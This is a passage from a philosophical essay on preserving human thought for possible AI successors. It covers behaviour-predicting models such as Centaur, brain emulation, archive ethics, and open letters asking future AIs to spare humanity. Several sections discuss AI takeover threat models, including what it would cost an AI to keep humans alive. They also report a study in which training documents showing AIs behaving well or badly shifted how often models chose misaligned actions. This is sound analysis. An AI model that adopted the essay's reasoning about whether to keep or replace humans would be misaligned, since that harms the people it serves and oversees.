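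Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships hunting for treasure, and Centaur could predict people's choices when the same game involved magic carpets. It beat Llama at predicting people's answers to law-school admission questions, although the team had deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of its training data. In simple economic games, it predicted human players' moves 64 per cent of the time but an artificial agent's only 35 per cent, and human guessers had shown a similar gap. Its internal activity also matched brain scans of people playing the treasure game better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained it on brain data.

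Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in their dataset, Psych-101, come mostly from rich Western societies, and that they had to leave out experiments that don't work as text. Even without these gaps, such a dataset would keep less than a good interviewer does. It would record that Rakmat, a peasant Luria interviewed, put the log with the tools, but not his remark about firewood, which lets us follow his thinking.

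### Whether predicting choices captures thinking

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers called the AI model Centaur "absurd". People can usually hold about seven digits in mind, but according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, and that they could prompt it to respond in a millisecond. Bowers compares the model and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time although they work differently. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even if the model behaved like a person in such tests, it is unclear what psychologists would learn about the mind.

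Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of human memory should rule out people who remember long lists of words better than short ones, because nobody does. But Centaur could learn to predict such people just as easily as it learned to predict us. It also stopped learning when its training ended, whereas the people in the experiments kept learning throughout.

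A model can predict people well one step at a time and still differ greatly from them. Suppose a woman is choosing between two slot machines, and halfway through the game the better machine becomes the worse one. After a few losses, she switches. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right nearly every time, but it would never switch machines if it were used to play the game.

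In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play this game alone. It responded only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never adapted. The unmodified Llama was worse at prediction but adapted more normally. Binz and colleagues had reported that in another slot-machine game, Centaur playing alone won about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. In a version of that game, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur lacked people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. Playing alone is the more important test for a record of human thought, because once humans have gone, nobody will be there to supply the previous choice.

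Another worry is that Centaur's predictions don't depend on the instructions it is given. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task instructions with an order to choose J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J, but it still predicted the original participants' choices, and did so better than the specialised models on all four tasks.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined this charge more thoroughly, using eight smaller models trained in the same way and 27 experiments. When they removed the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over random guessing. When they also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. So the models rely on much of the same information as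 the participants. Oh and Gobet still deny that this explains how anyone makes a choice. They think such models are useful for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory has left to explain.

On this evidence, Centaur keeps a good deal about what people choose in laboratories and much less about how they make those choices. It can therefore help predict what people will do without revealing much about how they think.

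Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later enlarged the record in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembling nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The data include several studies of children and of different cultures. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that the gap has widened in newer models. An archive that kept only the chatbots would therefore be a poorer record of human choices than one that kept the raw models. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and education hardly improved its predictions of that person's answers.

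*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with individuals. Its model, Chiron, uses a person's questionnaires, essays or online posts to predict answers that were withheld from it. Its accuracy averaged 50 per cent across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for leading general-purpose models. This is an improvement, but someone who could predict your answers with only 50 per cent accuracy would not know you very well.

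Researchers have also begun to use Centaur in place of volunteers. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran experiments on simulated participants and developed theories from the results, and some of these theories also held for real people. B's minds could keep studying human psychology this way long after humans were gone, but if they came to doubt one of the model's answers, they could not test it on real people.

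### Preserved and emulated brains

A brain might keep information that a list of choices leaves out. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is only a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

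To copy a particular person's brain, someone first has to preserve it. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig's brain so well that its connections still looked intact under an electron microscope. The method, which would kill a living patient, fixes the brain with chemicals and then cools it to about −135°C. Nobody has yet read a memory from a brain in this state. When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in 2025, the median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that any long-term memories could be extracted from a brain's preserved structure.

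Mapping a preserved brain usually means cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging every slice, and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of a tiny worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. A wiring diagram also isn't enough to determine how the neurons behave. No one has simultaneously recorded the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

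The most advanced brain emulations so far are of fruit flies. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the simulated fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that Eon's fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A human emulation with the same defect could not form new memories either.

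In September 2026 scientists released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, and people online soon shared demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reports that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the whole path from sensation to movement, and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies".

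### Record or continuation

Suppose someone eventually emulates a human brain, and the emulation remembers, learns and talks as the original person did. While it was only a file, it would be a record, but one more like the seeds Norway stores in a vault on Svalbard than like a photograph of a wheat field. Once it was running, it would be a mind thinking in a human way, for the same reasons we do, so human thinking would have continued, or resumed after a gap.

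A way of thinking could continue in an emulation whether or not the emulation would be the same person. Ways of thinking pass from one person to another all the time, as Welsh passes from a mother to her daughter. If Anna has her brain scanned before she dies, it matters enormously to her whether she or someone new will wake up with her memories, but her way of thinking could continue in either case.

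Consciousness matters more, because an emulation that felt nothing would lack part of how humans think. Shiller's argument from similar inner processes applies much better to a faithful emulation than to Centaur, which resembles us mostly in its answers. People who think experience requires a living body would still see even a perfect emulation as only a very detailed record.

If running emulations count as human thinkers, a future that contains them is more like B with a human community added. But a single emulated person among alien minds might be as lonely as the last speaker of a language, who still knows it but has nobody to speak it with. To keep the tradition going, emulated people would need one another, something like bodies, and newcomers to teach. As a living community, though, their thinking might drift over enough generations as far from ours as Italian has from Latin. Storing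 a copy without ever running it would prevent this drift, but the copy would not think.

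## Reasons to preserve human thought, and for whom

A copy of a human mind can be worth storing even if it never thinks, just as people keep letters from relatives who will never write again. The reasons to store it depend on who is supposed to benefit. For example, home videos matter a lot to a family but would probably matter very little to a mind a thousand years from now.

### The living

People alive today are the most certain to benefit. A granddaughter can listen to her grandmother's stories next week, and learners of Cornish can use the old plays now. A record might also console people who expect human thinking to end, by sparing them some of the despair that Scheffler described. One reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), an open letter to a future AI, commented that its arguments had eased severe anxiety about the subject.

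An archive of human thought can console the living even if it doesn't outlast us, as long as people believe it will. But an archivist who encouraged that belief while using tapes that crumble in ten years would be deceiving them. To console people honestly, the archivist also has to try to preserve human thought for later minds.

### The dead

Many people in the past made great sacrifices for later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that humanity would wrong these people by choosing to die out, even unanimously, because doing so would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, a stranger called Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift.

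If this is right, extinction has victims among the dead. Finneron-Burns had held that people who will never be born cannot complain, but the dead did exist. She replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes people can benefit from being brought into existence. She also denies that we can betray the trust of people with whom we never had an agreement. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, they don't betray you by spending it on a new kitchen.

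Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though perhaps with good enough reason. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so we need not say when its benefits are complete. The strength of our duty depends on how much we could affect the sacrifice's worth, how much we would have to give up, and how well the duty fits the burdens we are already inclined to bear. As for existence, most of us are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed Soviet orders during a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Many of us would never have been born after such a war, so our gratitude makes little sense unless existing can be good for us.

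The argument gives us a much stronger reason to reject an empty planet than to reject B. Kaczmarek and Beard say that we wrong benefactors by ignoring the reasons their sacrifices create, and that the benefactors' own wishes don't settle whether we have wronged them. So our duty is to get as much good as we can from what the dead gave us, and by every score we have, B contains more good than A. A nurse who died fighting cholera wanted later people to be healthy. If civilisation survived partly because of her, and B's minds flourish as a result, she did not die for nothing. The argument supports A more clearly when the good in question was itself a human practice, as when a teacher went to prison for giving lessons in a banned language.

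Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, doubts that we have duties to the dead but distinguishes projects that can be completed from those that can only be continued. Science is the first kind because it aims to understand nature, so we can ask how much is left to do. Art has no such goal. Knutzen compares the first kind of project to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share the victory although they are dead when the team wins. Knutzen has human runners in mind, but a successor that learned from our scientists could presumably take over from them. An archive would let B's minds do this and show them whose work they were continuing. It couldn't do the same for stand-up comedy, because comedy has no goal for them to reach.

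### Successors, or nobody at all

Later minds might want a record of human thought for reasons of their own. *Post-ASI Archaeology*, an essay by someone who builds personal digital archives, imagines a superintelligence searching human records to diagnose itself. If it wondered why it preferred elegant proofs to brute force, it might trace the preference to the taste of human mathematicians. It could have this reason without liking us, but only if its mind came partly from ours and the records contained something it couldn't learn more easily by examining itself. It might also decide that a trait it got from us was a mistake, and remove it.

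Suppose instead that no mind ever looks at the archive. Knutzen describes people forming a long chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although nobody will see it from there and the participants get nothing out of it. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless. An archive on a planet without minds seems similarly pointless, because it would store records of people without anyone to remember them.

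Some people nevertheless think that remembrance matters even when it benefits nobody. We may feel, for example, that someone should look after the grave of a man who left no family. The feeling only applies if there is someone to do the remembering, so it doesn't support keeping an archive without readers, but it might apply to B. The minds in B could think it fitting to know where they came from, whether or not the knowledge was useful. That is a reason for them to remember us, and for us to make it possible. It is hard to see how it could justify a large expense, because it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share the feeling.

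### Keeping the choice open

The argument from reversibility doesn't require us to know how valuable human thinking is. Its best-known version concerns our survival. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, points out that an AI that spares humanity can change its mind later, but one that exterminates us can't. Similar reasoning applies to records, since we can delete an archive later but can't interview people who have died.

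Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that later minds will judge human thinking worth restoring. If they do, there is a 5 per cent chance that the record will be good enough for them to do it. Restoring human thinking would be worth 10,000, and making the record costs 10. The expected value is

0.10 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 50,

which is five times the cost, even though there is only one chance in 200 that the record will ever serve this purpose.

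The 5 per cent figure is little more than a guess. Texts and films would probably not be enough by themselves, and preserved brains may not be either. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the record is only just worthwhile.

The value of 10,000 is even more controversial. Someone who sees no loss in B would put it close to zero. Cohen's conservatism doesn't clearly support a high figure either, because it applies only to what still exists. People who care about the human tradition might see its revival as much better than nothing but not quite the same, which is how many see the revival of Cornish. The table shows the record's expected value under different assumptions, keeping the first probability at 10 per cent.

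| Value if restored | 1% chance the record suffices | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |

Anyone who wants to build an archive can find a number here that justifies it, so the calculation shouldn't persuade a sceptic. It is more useful for comparing records. If filming ordinary conversations made a record twice as likely to suffice, filming them would double the record's expected value, whichever row we believed.

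The calculation also leaves out a possible harm. *Post-ASI Archaeology* raises the fear that a later mind might recreate humans to study suffering. If this had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and a value of −100,000, the expected harm would be 100, twice the expected benefit in the original example. A dictionary is unlikely to lead to this. The danger comes from records detailed enough to bring back someone who can suffer, and these are also the records most likely to let later minds restore human thinking.

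Another objection is that archives may give people an excuse to let the living practice end. A council that has just paid for a dictionary of a minority language may feel freer to close the last school that teaches in it. On the same numbers, this would be a mistake. If a community still thought in a human way when later minds came to value it, those minds would have nothing to restore, so the 5 per cent would become 100 per cent and the expected value would be 1,000 instead of 50. The record therefore replaces only a twentieth of what the living community offers, before counting what the community is worth in the meantime. But refusing to make the dictionary would not keep the school open, so the objection is a reason to fund both.

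### Letters to a successor

Several people have written to future AIs directly, hoping their letters will end up in AI training data. Miller and colleagues built on Turchin's message, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised their letter as *Epistle to the Successor*. *Forget-me-not*, by a junior AI specialist at a Polish university, assembles about 40 arguments based on decision theory, game theory, risk and long-term usefulness. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post announcing it, under a rule against text that relies heavily on AI.

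The letters mostly address an AI that doesn't care about us. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* openly appeals to usefulness instead of morality, and suggests that humans might notice an AI's blind spots. The first six arguments in the table, which draws mainly on Chakrabarti, could in principle persuade an AI with completely alien goals. The last three would work only on an AI that shares some of our values.

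| Reason to keep humans | What the successor must want or expect | Could a record do instead? |
|---|---|---|
| We may prove useful later | It is unsure what will serve its goals | Often |
| Other AIs will trust it more if it respects our property | It will have to trade with them | No |
| It may be in a simulation that tests how it treats us | It wants to pass | No |
| Aliens may judge it by how it treated us | It may meet them | No |
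| AIs that it creates may learn to spare their creators | It will create some | No |
| Human thinking may complement its own | It wants to solve problems better | Perhaps, if the record includes a good model of us |
| There may be a universal morality that protects us | It would obey such a morality | No |
| The preferences of conscious beings may count for more | It cares about consciousness | No |
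| It is our "mind child", formed by our culture | It cares about its origins | Partly |

The argument that we might be useful later may not protect us for long, because a superintelligence might quickly work out whether we would be. One commenter on Miller and colleagues' letter, writing as an indifferent AI, said it would probably keep us only until it had worked that out.

The arguments about simulations and aliens resemble Pascal's wager, because they depend on the AI acting on possibilities that may be remote. Turchin considers the objection that such possibilities cancel out, and replies that keeping us carries little risk while the possible benefits are large. But if an AI has no idea who is running its simulation, the simulators might equally be testing whether it wastes resources on us.

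An AI would need few resources to keep humans alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very weak motive would therefore be enough, but the AI would still need one. *But why would the AI kill us?* illustrates this with horses. We no longer need them for work, and the ones that remain are there because some people like them.

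A record would take even fewer resources. Turchin estimates that information about humans could fit into a few milligrams of advanced computing material, while a small group of living people would need a space base weighing up to several thousand tonnes. Housing all of humanity in space would take about 100 billion tonnes, roughly one 60-billionth of the Earth's mass. Turchin also asks an AI that feels it must kill us to do so reversibly, by freezing or scanning our brains. An AI that was interested only in our possible usefulness might well keep only the record. This is a more serious version of the objection about the council and its dictionary, but destroying our archives wouldn't help, because an AI this powerful could scan us itself.

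Most of these arguments address indifferent machines, but B's minds are more morally consistent than we are, so the last three arguments should interest them more than the threat of a hidden test. Chakrabarti admits that slavery and factory farming leave humans poorly placed to ask for mercy, but adds that we are a work in progress and that many of us opposed these practices. B's minds could accept this and still not want us in charge, but they would need a further reason to want human thinking gone. A universal morality might still favour B, as Singer's probably would. Chakrabarti leaves room for this by asking only for a delay of perhaps hundreds of years, and by inviting the successor to argue that we should give way.

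Many readers objected that a superintelligence would already know every argument in the letters. Turchin mainly hopes to reach AIs at an earlier stage, and puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent. There is now some evidence on whether this sort of text can affect an AI through its training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch and asked them what an AI assistant should do in difficult situations, such as designing its own successor. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would serve the AI's own ends. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents in which AIs behaved well in such situations lowered this to 9 per cent, while adding documents in which they behaved badly instead raised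 it to 51 per cent. The good examples also helped on questions that no added document had covered, and the benefit persisted after later training.

This makes the letters' general strategy more plausible than it sounds, but the added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, or some 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a letter of 10,000 tokens would be one part in 50 million. The documents also showed AIs behaving well rather than arguing that they should, as the letters do. A large body of stories about AIs and humans living together might do more for us than even the best single letter.

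### Consent and cost

Nearly everyone whose words are in an archive was writing or speaking to someone other than its future readers. A woman who asked a chatbot about her marriage, for example, wasn't writing for posterity. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod published them. Most readers are glad he did, but that doesn't show that Kafka had no grounds for complaint.

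For ordinary documents, delaying access answers much of the objection. If an archive seals private papers for a century or two, it spares the writers and their children embarrassment, and later minds lose nothing by waiting. Delay helps less when the knowledge belongs to a group. Damin belonged to initiated Lardil men, for example, so it would be reasonable to ask Lardil people today who may hear recordings of it.

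Preserved brains need a much stricter rule. Reading a dead man's diary may wrong him, but waking a copy of him creates someone who can be lonely or in pain. People also want very different things done with their minds after death. Turchin asks future AIs for resurrection from a person's digital traces, while *Post-ASI Archaeology* expresses the hope that its author's mind would make a bad test case for anyone studying suffering. Since we can't ask the dead which they would prefer, an archive should preserve a brain for possible revival only if its owner asked for this. That would make the record less representative and less likely to suffice, but it would reduce the worst risks.

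It can also seem wrong to spend money on minds that may never exist while living people go hungry. Knutzen allows that making sure everyone has enough to eat may matter more than sending another space probe, even though only the probe gives us a reason to want the human story to go on. Feeding people could likewise matter more than keeping archives. In the reversibility example, the record's expected value was 50, five times its cost. But if the same money would do 60 units of good for children with malaria, we should spend it on them, especially since that good would be far more certain.

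This objection is strong against mapping human brains at a cost of trillions of dollars, but much weaker against recording the last speakers of a language, which costs little, can't wait, and often benefits the speakers' own grandchildren. It also doesn't count against letters that people write in their spare time.

### What to do about our cruelty

No archive keeps everything, so somebody has to choose what to preserve. *Post-ASI Archaeology* presents this choice as a dilemma. Keeping everything we can may pass on racism and superstition to the minds that learn from us, but keeping only what we are proud of will give them a false account of how we came to think as we did.

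Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that the first danger is easier to manage than one might fear. In another version, they removed most of the text about AI, including stories about evil machines, instead of adding good examples. Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent, compared with a fall to 9 per cent when they added good examples. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good examples alone. The parallel is loose because they removed text about AI rather than human cruelty. But the results give some reason to think that a mind can learn from a record of bad behaviour without copying it, provided the record also contains enough good examples.

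A curated record has a more basic problem if its purpose is to let later minds decide whether human thinking was worth restoring. They can't decide fairly from a selection made by humans, who have a stake in the outcome. If they revived us on the strength of our proverbs and string quartets, they might not expect our cruelty. Leaving out that cruelty would also remove much of the evidence that we improved, since nobody could understand what the abolitionists achieved from an archive that omitted slavery.

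*Post-ASI Archaeology* recommends keeping the failures, labelled as failures, along with the dissenting views of the time and an explanation of what went wrong. This is probably the best policy for anything that isn't private, but some labels will be wrong. An archivist in 1750 might have labelled the case against slavery a well-meaning error. Archivists should therefore sign and date their labels and store them apart from the documents, so that later readers can read the documents without them and judge the archivists too.
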